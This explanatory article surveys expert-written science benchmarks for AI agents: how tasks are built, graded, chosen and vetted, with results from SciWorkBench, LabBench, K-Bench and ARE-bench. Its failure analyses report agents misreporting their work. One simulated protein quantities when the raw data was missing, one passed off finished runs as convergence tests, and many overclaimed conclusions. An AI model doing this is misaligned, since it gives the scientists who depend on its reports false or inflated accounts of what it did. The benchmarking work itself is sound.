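# Expert-written benchmarks for AI agents in professional science: how researchers write, vet and grade the tasks

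## What an expert-written science benchmark is and where the idea came from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, used to compare AI systems. Each system's result is usually a single percentage. In an expert-written benchmark, specialists in the field being tested write both the tasks and the marking standards, so a chemist sets the chemistry problem and decides what a correct answer must contain. Early benchmarks of this kind for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) looked like university exams, but many newer ones are closer to a morning's work for a researcher, where the system is given data files and has to produce a result.

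### What an agent task consists of

A language model by itself only turns text, and often images, into text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to finish a task over many steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, passes it the results and controls when it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

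The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so a score belongs to the pair. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is explicit that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. (Anthropic has a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the software that hands out the tasks and collects the marks.)

An agent also needs a place to work, usually a container, which is a sealed, reproducible computer environment that holds the data and software for one task. In a container, every attempt starts from the same state. Otherwise, an agent might fail because a machine had the wrong version of a statistics package, or succeed because an earlier attempt had left useful files behind.

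Put together, an agent task has these parts:

- an instruction in ordinary language, which states what result the author wants and in what form;
- the data that the work starts from, such as instrument readings, images or gene sequences;
- the environment, normally a container;
- a reference solution, which is the author's own worked solution;
- a verifier or a rubric.

The reference solution is for the benchmark's makers, and the agent must not see it. Anthropic explains that it shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts correct work. A verifier is a program that checks the agent's output files and returns pass or fail, which works when the result is, for example, a number with a known tolerance. For open-ended work such as a recommendation, authors write a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. The rubric is applied by a person or by a model judge, which is a language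 model used in place of a human marker.

Benchmarks package these parts differently. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components of a task in Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of agents at the command line: an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution. The data is inside the container. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a set of tasks from real laboratory work, also runs in containers but uses rubrics for grading.

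A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task. The Terminal-Bench team wrote software called Harbor to run trials, and Harbor's *Overview* describes the sequence. Harbor starts the environment, the agent works in it until it finishes, and then a test script examines what the agent left behind and writes a number to a file. The resolution rate is the share of trials that pass. If an agent attempts each of 70 tasks three times and 63 of the 210 trials pass, its resolution rate is 30%.

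### The exam period

As recently as 2023, a hard science test for a language model was a list of questions. The best known was GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues. The name refers to graduate-level, "Google-proof" questions and answers, meaning that a search engine won't settle the questions. Domain experts wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions (Mercor, *GPQA Diamond*), which cover biology, physics and chemistry (Inspect Evals, *GPQA*).

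GPQA stood out for its comparison of two groups of people. Experts with doctoral-level training in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25%. Web access therefore helped the outsiders very little, which is good evidence that the questions required training in the subject. The experts' score is harder to interpret. They disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time, which could mean that the questions were very hard, that some of the key's answers were wrong, or both.

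Models overtook both groups quickly. *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By August 2026 the highest score that Mercor listed for GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, was 94.2%, or about a dozen wrong answers. Two leading models might now differ by three or four questions, for reasons that may have nothing to do with science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model answered the questions that Fable refused on safety grounds. When the testers counted those refusals as failures, the score fell sharply, even though the model's knowledge of chemistry was the same.

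A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates the best systems. MMLU, an older and broader test, had already reached that point, with leading models scoring above 90%, and this was the stated reason for building Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam and later described it in *Nature* in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They crowdsourced the questions from academics, with nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. From a prize pool of $500,000, the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

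The public exam has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The organisers also kept a private set to detect models that had merely learned the public one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer, which a program can mark. One published sample question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first had to try each question on leading models, and with few exceptions a question went forward only if the models failed it. They made over 70,000 such attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

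The first scores were correspondingly low, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, which took only the questions without images. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a top score of 48.4% in February 2026, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and puts human experts at around 90% in their own domains. By August, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5%, again with an older model answering the questions it refused.

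Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated at 55.5%, so it can still distinguish strong models from weaker ones, although critics have found errors in its answer key that make high scores harder to compare. A more basic limitation is that the organisers prohibited open-ended questions so that answers could be marked automatically, and most of a scientist's work is open-ended. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI themselves acknowledged that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but would not, on its own, suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

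### From short answers to research work

Least squares is the standard way to fit a curve to measurements. An examiner might ask what the method minimises, and any current model can answer in one line that it is the sum of the squared gaps between the measured values and the curve, Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

Suppose an astronomer gives an agent a folder of spectrometer readings, which record how bright a source is at each wavelength, and asks for the width of one spectral line and its uncertainty. The detector saturated on the brightest readings, the background drifted during the night, and the calibration file comes from a different session. The formula is the same as before, but because it squares the gaps, one bad reading ten units off the curve counts as much as a hundred readings one unit off. The astronomer doesn't mention the saturated readings, so the agent has to notice them. If it leaves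 them in, it may well report a width that is precise but wrong.

A request like the astronomer's is a workflow task, which asks for the result of multi-step research. Such tasks are hard partly because, as Anthropic points out, mistakes can propagate and compound over many steps. A model can therefore score in the nineties on an exam and still be a poor assistant. For example, if an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and nothing catches the errors, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

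Benchmark makers moved gradually towards workflow tasks. In 2024 FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks such as reading figures, finding faults in laboratory protocols and manipulating DNA sequences. *K-Bench* (2026) places it in a second generation of life-science tests, whose content moved closer to what practising scientists do. The format changed less, and LAB-Bench was still multiple-choice. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a concession to easy grading and lists others: LAB-Bench supplied DNA sequences only as text in the question, and it showed figures without the papers they came from.

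LABBench2 removes some of these simplifications. Each question about a figure comes in three versions: the model receives the figure as an image, receives the whole paper and has to locate the right figure, or, in the hardest version, receives neither and has to find the paper first. Across the kinds of task that both benchmarks cover, models scored between 26% and 46% lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic framing. That is plausible, but they also wrote mostly new questions, so harder content may explain some of it.

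The container and the verifier came from software engineering, where it was already routine to check work by running the code and seeing whether it passed tests. Terminal-Bench brought this method to agents, and version 2.0 has 89 tasks such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Scientists could use the same tools for their own tasks. *COMPOSITE-STEM*, from April 2026, combines them with expert-written science questions. It has 70 tasks in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, written mainly by contributors to Humanity's Last Exam and similar projects, and its agents run in Harbor containers. Putting a question in a container does not make it research work, however. Only 18 of the 70 tasks supply any files, and for 35 of them the grader just compares the agent's final answer with a stored one.

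### Three benchmarks from 2026

Terminal-Bench-Science is the most direct transfer of the software model to science. Researchers at Stanford University lead it, and the Terminal-Bench team built it with scientists who contribute tasks through an open process. The team announced in March 2026 that the project was under way, and in its call for contributions it asked scientists for workflows from their own research, such as model fitting and the processing of instrument data. Version 0.1 followed in August with 70 tasks, according to the project's website: 19 from the life sciences, 17 from the physical sciences, 17 from mathematics, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences. An agent works in a container and must produce a concrete result, such as an analysis, a simulation, a proof or a piece of code, which task-specific tests then check. The best agent at release had a resolution rate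 of 30.0%, according to Terminal-Bench, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page has since listed 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI built with Tacit Labs, came out on 17 June 2026. It is much larger, with 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) compares each task to a request a scientist might make to a knowledgeable collaborator. In one task, the model receives data on gene activity at many points across a slice of a cervical tumour. It has to group the points, identify the dominant cell type in each group and recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient. Each task is scored with a rubric, which has 25 criteria on average.

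*LifeSciBench* tests models in a single turn, in which the model gets the prompt and files once and gives one final response. It may browse the web, but it can't ask what the scientist meant or get feedback on a first attempt. Liu, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an exchange over several turns is arguably closer to real use, but they chose a single turn because it isolates performance on a self-contained problem. The benchmark therefore tests professional judgement but not agency, so a good score is no evidence that a model can complete a long job when one approach fails and it has to find another.

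LabBench is the smallest of these benchmarks, with 20 tasks. Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for partners, published it on 28 September 2026. Each task reconstructs a decision that a real laboratory made in drug discovery or genomics. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes the tasks as snapshots. The agent receives the records that existed when the scientists had to decide, but not their interpretation or their choice, and it must commit to a next step. In one task, it looks at measurements of DNA fragments from several trial preparations and picks the conditions for preparing the samples. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no grading criteria, which are tied to what the laboratory decided. No experiment takes place during the test, so the agent never sees the consequences of its choice.

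Gamow's LabBench and FutureHouse's LAB-Bench are unrelated despite their similar names. LAB-Bench is two years older and uses multiple-choice questions to test separate skills, such as reading a figure or spotting an error in a protocol. In Gamow's test, an agent has to weigh a whole set of records and decide what the laboratory should do next.

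## Choosing which scientific work to test

Before anyone writes a task, the makers of a benchmark have to decide what a reader should be able to conclude about an agent from a good score, and which parts of research they must sample to support that conclusion. A single score is unlikely to serve both a biologist who wants an agent to analyze sequencing data and a research director who wants its advice on which experiment to fund, because they need to know different things about the agent.

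Broad conclusions require many tasks. Varying the instruments and the faults in the data may be enough to show that an agent can measure spectral lines. Showing that it is useful to life scientists requires tasks from many fields and many kinds of work. LifeSciBench covers seven fields and seven kinds of work, so its 750 tasks average only about 15 for each of the 49 combinations. Terminal-Bench-Science has eight Earth science tasks, so an agent that solves one more of them gains 12.5 percentage points in that field, which is weak evidence that it has become better at Earth science in general.

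### Abilities that recall doesn't supply

Researchers at Alibaba Group and several universities published *SciWorkBench* in November 2026. They accepted 98 of 647 candidate tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The data comes from published papers or contributors' own projects. The instructions describe the problem without prescribing an analysis, so agents have to choose a method themselves, and some failed to recognize whether a method fit the data.

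In one task, the agent starts from raw magnetometer readings and has to work out, among other things, how strong a reverse field would demagnetise the sample. A magnetic material responds differently while the field rises and while it falls, so the readings form a loop with two branches. The analyst has to separate the branches by the order in which the instrument recorded the readings. Some agents recognised that this effect, known as hysteresis, was relevant but still made the mistake of fitting the loop as an ordinary curve.

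Flawed or missing data calls for a different kind of judgement. In another task, the agent had to measure the proteins in samples of mixed human and microbial material, but found that the raw mass-spectrometry files were unavailable. A careful scientist would have stopped and said so. The agent instead simulated an analysis from a sequence file and annotation tables, so its protein quantities were not based on any measurements.

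Sometimes the data is complete but supports more than one explanation. *SciWorkBench* has a task about ruthenium oxide catalysts, which help to split water in acid. Some versions last far longer than others, with recorded durations from 64 seconds to 549 hours. The agent receives more than 100 files of electrical tests, spectra, diffraction data and measurements of dissolved metal. It must pick one of five explanations and set out the evidence for and against each. One explanation is that the ruthenium dissolves; another, the reference answer, is that processes inside the catalyst and at its surface act together. Naming the right explanation earns only 5 of the 100 points, so a lucky guess adds little to the score. But 20 points go to an audit of the files, including a correct count of 492,284 numerical cells, which tests diligence more than the ability to weigh evidence.

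An agent also has to notice its own mistakes. In a quantum-physics simulation, one agent had to show that its answer had converged, meaning that finer approximations no longer changed it. The agent varied several settings, got nearly identical values and presented them as convergence tests. But it had checked only that the runs finished, so it couldn't rule out that the settings had no effect on the calculation, perhaps because of a bug.

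Practical limits matter most when the work leads to further laboratory experiments. In one synthetic-biology task, the agent must design a small set of DNA constructs for the next round of measurements. Because the set is small, each construct has to help distinguish between rival explanations of the earlier results. The agent checked that its sequences, primers and assembly plans were valid, but neglected the comparisons that the set was meant to allow.

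An agent's ability to choose the next experiment is hard to test with published data, because papers seldom record the options that a laboratory rejected. Gamow Labs used laboratory records instead. In one of its LabBench tasks, four compounds kill cells, and one of them triggers unusually strong early activity in NF-κB, a signalling pathway that responds to stress and infection. No experiment so far shows whether this activity causes the cells to die or only accompanies their death. The agent has to propose the next two experiments and rank them.

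*SciWorkBench* groups its agents' failures into three recurring weaknesses. Agents often have the relevant scientific knowledge but don't turn it into the right procedure. They are also poor at combining text, numbers and images. When measuring particles in microscope images, some judged sizes by eye, while others relied on brightness alone and counted artefacts as particles. Finally, they rarely correct themselves on scientific grounds. They tend to check that the code ran and the files exist, so an agent working out a crystal structure may keep refining a chemically implausible model when it should reconsider the symmetry it assumed at the start.

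The best of 13 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, averaged 57.38 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 57.31. Newer versions of both models were already in use by November, so these figures probably understate what agents could do then. The published failures are selected examples that make the weaknesses easy to understand, but they don't show which weakness is most common or how many points agents lose because of each one.

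### Checkable results or professional judgement

Terminal-Bench's call for contributions to Terminal-Bench-Science sets three criteria for tasks. A task must be scientifically grounded, meaning it comes from a real research workflow, preferably the contributor's own. It must be objectively verifiable, with concrete outputs such as numerical results or statistical fits. It must also be difficult, as the team wanted leading models to complete only 10–20% of the tasks at release.

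The call excludes hypothesis generation and literature review, partly because a program can't check them and partly because the team wants to encourage a reliable scientific assistant, not to replace scientists in the creative and intellectual parts of research. The second reason matters somewhat because the team hopes that AI companies will optimise their models against the tasks. If they do, the choice of tasks will influence what future models are good at.

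Carrying out research and thinking about it overlap, though. Choosing which readings to discard before measuring a spectral line takes judgment, even if the output is a single number. A verifier can test that choice if a bad one leads to a wrong number. It is less reliable when two defensible choices lead to different numbers, and it can't test whether the line was worth measuring.

The difficulty criterion is based on how models perform, not on the science, so it also excludes routine work that agents already do well. An agent that resolves 30% of the tasks could therefore be able to do much more than 30% of computational science.

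*SciWorkBench* rates Terminal-Bench-Science as having little or no coverage of decisions under noise, uncertainty or competing explanations. This rating is weak evidence, because SciWorkBench gets full marks in every column of the same comparison. But a benchmark does risk losing coverage of such decisions when a program must be able to check every result.

To choose what LifeSciBench would test, Liu and colleagues surveyed practising scientists about the workflows they use most often in applied research, then grouped the answers into seven categories.

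| Workflow | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evidence handling | Extracting, comparing and combining evidence from papers, figures, regulatory documents and experimental results |
| Analysis | Statistical, computational or mechanistic analysis of data |
| Design and optimisation | Designing molecules, assays, experiments, protocols or screening strategies |
| Scientific reasoning | Explaining mechanisms, evaluating hypotheses, reasoning under uncertainty |
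| Validation and operations | Troubleshooting, quality control, feasibility and planning |
| Translation | Connecting laboratory findings to patients, trials and safety |
| Scientific communication | Summarising or rewriting findings for a particular audience |

This covers much of what Terminal-Bench-Science leaves out, including reading papers and judging hypotheses. LifeSciBench also deliberately leaves its prompts somewhat open, so a model has to work out how much detail the scientist needs and how confident the evidence allows it to be. In the cervical tumour task, for example, one criterion gives points for suggesting a particular drug only if the response also acknowledges that the drug is not yet an established treatment for that cancer.

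One drawback of this breadth is that some tasks are quite small, such as identifying the germline (the inherited antibody gene) behind an engineered antibody. About a fifth of the tasks involve only one step of reasoning. The survey was about applied research and every task writer had worked in industry, so the seven categories fit work at a drug company better than work in, say, an ecology department. Liu and colleagues also point out that many realistic tasks combine several categories. A low score under "translation" may therefore reflect a failure of analysis.

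### Choosing the next experiment

Gamow Labs chose a much narrower range of work to test. Five agents attempted each of its 20 tasks once. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 with 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 18.4%. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for Astra runs from 34% to 48%), and the two leaders are effectively tied. Astra was much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per task compared with 35 for Opus.

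The agents were much better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. Reilly and colleagues report that agents passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something is, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Opus did best on the 70 criteria for experiment design, with 9%. These figures are a better guide to whether agents can plan experiments than the overall score, because nearly two-thirds of the benchmark's 406 criteria belong to tasks that Gamow classes as analysis.

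Such low scores could mean that the models don't know enough biology or that the criteria are unreasonable. Reilly and colleagues tested both explanations in a small experiment. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each prompt, pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had without stating the answer. Astra then got all five right, and its score on every task rose.

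| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Assessing which RNA transcripts may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Weighing evidence about DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare a DNA library | 35% | 40% |

In the drug-response task, which is about NF-κB, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment before they got the hint, a test of whether NF-κB activity drives cell death, but they ranked it second. The hint was: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

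In the DNA library task, the enzyme Tn5 cuts the DNA into fragments. All five agents preferred a trial preparation whose fragment sizes peaked at 238 base pairs. They ignored a broad shoulder of much larger fragments, a sign that the enzyme had left a lot of DNA uncut. The laboratory had chosen a preparation with a peak at 210 base pairs and a clean tail. After receiving a hint to judge the whole size distribution, Astra chose the laboratory's preparation, but its overall score rose by only five points.

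Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The NF-κB case supports this conclusion, since an agent that has designed the decisive test knows it exists. Luck is a poor explanation, even though Gamow ran each hinted task only once and on one model. With a 30% chance of getting each decision right on an unaided second attempt, Astra would get all five right about once in 400 tries.

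But the people who wrote the hints also supplied expert judgment, because knowing that a test of causation should come before everything else is a large part of what an experienced scientist brings to such a decision. The result is therefore encouraging for a scientist who works alongside an agent and can tell it what to look for, but less so for anyone who wants the agent to plan experiments alone.

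The answer key is also limited because it records what one laboratory decided. In the DNA library task, the measurements support the laboratory's choice. But another competent group might well disagree about which of two sensible experiments should come first.

### What scientists ask AI to do

Expert opinion about what matters in research can be wrong or out of date, and the companies that run AI models have usage records to compare it with. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A Chinese news report on the study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), puts reading and learning at 28% and writing and communication at 27%.

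By that measure, Terminal-Bench-Science misses most of what these scientists use ChatGPT for. LifeSciBench covers more of it, because two of its workflows are evidence handling and scientific communication. The study is also relevant to the exclusion of hypothesis generation, since 68% of the scientists had used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages. In about 23% of the messages about ideas, they asked directly for research questions. More often they brought a question or an idea of their own.

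A benchmark that copied these proportions would still be a bad one. Messages are a poor measure of work because a scientist may send ten to polish an abstract and only one to start an analysis that runs for hours. A wrong dose also does more harm than a clumsy sentence, and message counts don't reflect that difference. The sample is unusual too. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports criticism that the participants were already interested in AI. The article also reports criticism that OpenAI's team sorted the messages automatically without reading them, which protected privacy but ruled out a manual check.

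People tend to use tools for what the tools do well. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's summary of the findings, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use Claude most where AI already performs well, and not on the problems they rank as hardest. Choosing tasks in proportion to use would therefore make agents look good, which is the opposite of the effect of choosing tasks for difficulty.

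Usage data is more helpful for finding needs that a benchmark has overlooked. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for the output to be clarified, checked or revised. In the accompanying survey, 智东西 reports, the most common difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting output, named by 45.4% of respondents. A test that grades only the final result doesn't measure this time. An agent that shows its working and flags uncertain results could save a scientist hours and still get the same score as one that does neither.

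*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as faster computational work moved the bottleneck to physical experiments and validation. This is a decent argument for Gamow's choice of subject, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test gains more from an agent that picks the right one to test than from an agent that proposes more.

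### Tasks taken from real sessions

Some benchmark makers use requests that scientists have already sent, rather than deciding for themselves what work is representative. For *K-Bench*, K-Dense, a company that runs a scientific agent on the web, drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000. It kept the first message of each session word for word, along with any attached files, and 70% of the final tasks include at least one file. The median length is 96 bytes, about one sentence, for the shortest quarter of messages and over 6,000 bytes for the longest quarter.

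The advantage is that nobody cleaned up the requests. Many state the goal only partly, as real requests do, and an agent has to work from them anyway. Under these conditions, *K-Bench* found overclaiming, a weakness that a pass-or-fail test could easily hide. Its model judges flagged conclusions stronger than the work supports in 31.4% of their assessments. They also scored all nine models lower for scientific accuracy (6.22 out of 10 on average) than for communication (7.33).

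Real requests, however, come without answers. K-Bench has no reference solutions or human baseline, so grading depends entirely on three model judges who apply one general rubric. On that rubric, a score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. *K-Bench* therefore treats the order of the models as more trustworthy than their scores and leaves first place unresolved.

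K-Dense dropped 22 of the 200 sessions because at least one model did not complete them. Some models refuse certain requests on safety grounds, so the remaining 178 probably underrepresent sensitive areas of biology. All the requests come from one company's users, and outsiders can't inspect them because the tasks are private. K-Dense also kept only the first message of each session, which leaves out how the scientist reacted to the agent's work.

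Each task in *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts in the middle of a researcher's session with an agent. The team recruited researchers who supplied records of their work with agents and the complete project folders, and made 75 tasks from this material. For each task they chose one request, restored the folder to its state at that moment and summarised the earlier instructions that still applied, about ten on average. They did not clean up the folders, which contain 41 files on average, including outdated drafts and the remains of failed attempts, so the agent has to work out which files are still relevant.

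This setting exposes a kind of error that starting from scratch would hide. One researcher needed to repair a program that trains a neural network. Two agents got the training running again. One passed all 20 checks. The other passed 16 because it had changed calculations that the paper in the folder required, so its program no longer implemented the method the researcher was studying.

On ARE-bench an agent succeeds only if it passes every item on a task's checklist. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 66.2% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Lin and colleagues also scored the same work with and without the requirements that came from earlier instructions or the project's files. Three of the weaker models each succeeded on about 69% of tasks without those requirements, but when they were included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell to 40.0%, GLM-5.3-Flash to 31.6%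 and Kimi K3 to 28.4%. Some of the fall is automatic, since extra items can lower an all-or-nothing score but never raise it. The widening gap between models is more telling, with DeepSeek and Kimi less than half a percentage point apart on the shorter checklist and more than eleven points apart on the longer one.

These results somewhat support Gamow's finding about experiment design. The seven models passed the design items on an average of 59% of the tasks that had any, against 86% for preparing data and software. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a task with design items has between six and seven of them on average, while a task with data items has only two or three. But coding tasks have slightly more items than design tasks, and the models averaged 71% on those.

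ARE-bench can be scored with more certainty than K-Bench, but it is less representative. Lin and colleagues kept only work of medium or high difficulty whose goals they could reconstruct and whose outcome they could check from the record. Of the five failures they describe in most detail, four come from computing and one from a review article in biology. Both benchmarks also cover only work that scientists already give to agents. A decision that a group makes at the bench or in a meeting leaves no agent session to copy, so someone who was there has to write it down.

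## Recruiting and vetting the scientists who write tasks

Benchmark makers recruit task writers in two main ways. In an open call, anyone can propose a task, and the benchmark makers then judge the proposal. With a hired panel, they check people's qualifications first and take tasks only from those who pass.

Terminal-Bench-Science recruits scientists through an open call. They are asked to join Terminal-Bench's channel on the chat platform Discord, where they can try out an idea before filling in a proposal form. The team posts every proposal publicly. After an automatic review, an expert in the field decides whether the proposal should go ahead. If it does, the scientist builds the task and submits it through GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. Anyone can join the weekly meetings. Steven Dillmann, the Stanford researcher who leads the project, also presented it to astronomers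 at the AstroAI Workshop in June 2026.

Terminal-Bench counts 376 contributors in 22 countries, including everyone who proposed, built or reviewed a task. Only 70 of 920 proposals became tasks in the first release, so most contributors probably have no task of their own in it.

LifeSciBench hired a panel of 173 writers, who each needed a doctorate and at least two years' experience in industry. Liu and colleagues also wanted a good spread across computational, experimental, translational and clinical work. The writers wrote an average of more than four tasks each, so one person's blind spots can affect several tasks. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of professional work in fields from law to engineering, reduces this risk by taking at most three prompts from each expert.

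An open call favours people who already care about AI agents, can program and have time to spare. Its great advantage is that tasks are accepted on their quality, regardless of the author's seniority or fame. A panel reaches scientists who would never see a call on Discord, and its organisers can fill gaps in expertise, for example by hiring more immunologists. But a doctorate in immunology is weak evidence that someone can write a clear problem with a fair marking scheme, so a panel's tasks need review too.

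### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2026, combines the two routes on a large scale. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) started from the US government's classification of occupations, kept the work that people do at a computer and divided it into 55 fields. These include finance, law and animation, as well as genomics, neuroimaging, chemistry and atmospheric science. More than 300 experts contributed tasks based on projects they had already completed, typically over days or weeks.

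Of the 1,490 tasks in the June version, 960 came from outside submissions and the team commissioned the other 530. An advisory committee helps find specialists. Sun and colleagues describe its members as industry practitioners, but 13 of the 15 work at universities or research institutes, five of them at Berkeley. This academic membership suits the science tasks, since it includes the climate scientist Tapio Schneider and the chemist Teresa Head-Gordon, but it is less helpful for the tasks in finance or law.

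Contributors don't have to program. They supply a description, the input files, the software they used, the expected result and a way to grade it, and engineers turn this into a working task. Other experts then review it. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, one of the project's leaders admitted to renaming "reject" as "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors. The speaker said quality had stayed high, but 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for quality control when the paper came out.

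The public list of contributors gives 118 affiliations. Most are universities, but the list also includes banks such as Goldman Sachs, the AI developers Google and Meta, and two Californian high schools. More than 30 people appear only as independent contributors, so a reader can't tell from the list what they are experts in. The tasks may still be good, but confidence in them has to come from the review rather than from the contributors being called experts.

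The benchmark became influential within weeks. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI featured it in the July announcement of GPT-5.6, whose strongest version fully passed 30.6% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI has since listed a score of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 1.1. The Berkeley team now wants to expand the benchmark from about 1,500 tasks to 5,000 by the end of 2026. Growing that fast will make it hard to keep vetting contributors and their work as carefully.

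### Checks on contributors

Most science benchmarks publish their requirements for task writers but don't explain how they enforce them. Liu and colleagues state the degree and experience that LifeSciBench's writers needed, but not how anyone confirmed them. They give more detail about the 453 scientists who validated the finished tasks. These reviewers averaged 12 years' experience and 14 peer-reviewed publications, and 97% had a doctorate. The paper gives no comparable publication figures for the task writers.

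Benchmarks of office and professional work show more clearly what vetting involves. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), data vendors tested candidates' skills and reviewed their previous employers and seniority. A recruiter or an AI system interviewed them about their field. The vendors also assessed whether candidates could write clear prompts and reference answers, a sensible check because many excellent specialists can't.

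*Xpertbench* has the most demanding vetting procedure of the benchmarks discussed here. Candidates needed at least three years of practical experience and took an exam in their field. They then wrote a trial task under the same instructions as the real ones, and at least one senior specialist reviewed it. Candidates also learned how a professional task differs from an exam question. The trial task is probably the most useful check, since it directly tests how well a candidate writes tasks.

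Tasks written by experienced professionals can still have problems. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on banking, consulting and legal work. Its 256 experts had an average of 12.9 years of experience and came from the talent marketplace of Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. When other experts worked through 96 of the tasks from scratch, the organisers found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or other details in about 10% of them.

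It is also hard to tell whether a contributor has submitted text written by a language model. The original Terminal-Bench's *Contributing* page required people to write the task descriptions and solutions themselves, but allowed coding assistants to produce other files if a person checked them. The worry was that heavy use of assistants would make tasks artificially easy for the models being tested. In science, a model may also invent a plausible research problem that no laboratory has ever had.

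Other projects bring models into the process deliberately. The submission website for Agents' Last Exam has AI tools that help experts refine their proposals. For Xpertbench, a model wrote the first draft of each rubric and experts revised it. This saves time, but an expert who edits a draft may overlook a criterion the model left out.

| Check | Terminal-Bench-Science | LifeSciBench | Agents' Last Exam | *Xpertbench* |
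|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or experience | No minimum stated | Doctorate and two years in industry | No minimum stated | Three years' practical experience |
| Exam or trial task | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Both |
| References | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though some experts came through referrals |
| Review of tasks by other experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
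| Model-written text | No rule in its public announcements | No rule for writers mentioned | AI tools help with proposals | Models draft the rubrics |

None of the four describes a way to detect model-written tasks, so any rule against them depends on contributors' honesty. Faking a task is harder, though, when the contributor has to supply real data and answer a specialist's questions about the task. Terminal-Bench-Science is in a fairly good position here because much of that discussion takes place in public.

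### Pay, credit and influence

Scientists are busy, so a benchmark has to give them a reason to write tasks. The original Terminal-Bench offered co-authorship of its paper to anyone who earned six points.

| Contribution | Points |
|---|---|
| A complete task, with its description, environment, solution and tests | 2 |
| An adapter, which lets people run another benchmark through Terminal-Bench | 6 |
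| Help with engineering | 1 to 6 |

Each accepted task earned two points, and a scientist needed three accepted tasks to qualify as an author, while a programmer could qualify with a single adapter. Project leaders could award extra points and had the final say on the order of authors. Contributors got their points only after the team accepted the task, which gave them a reason to keep revising it. But an excellent task earned the same points as one that barely passed review, so anyone who mainly wanted to be an author would have done better to write three modest tasks than to spend a month on one.

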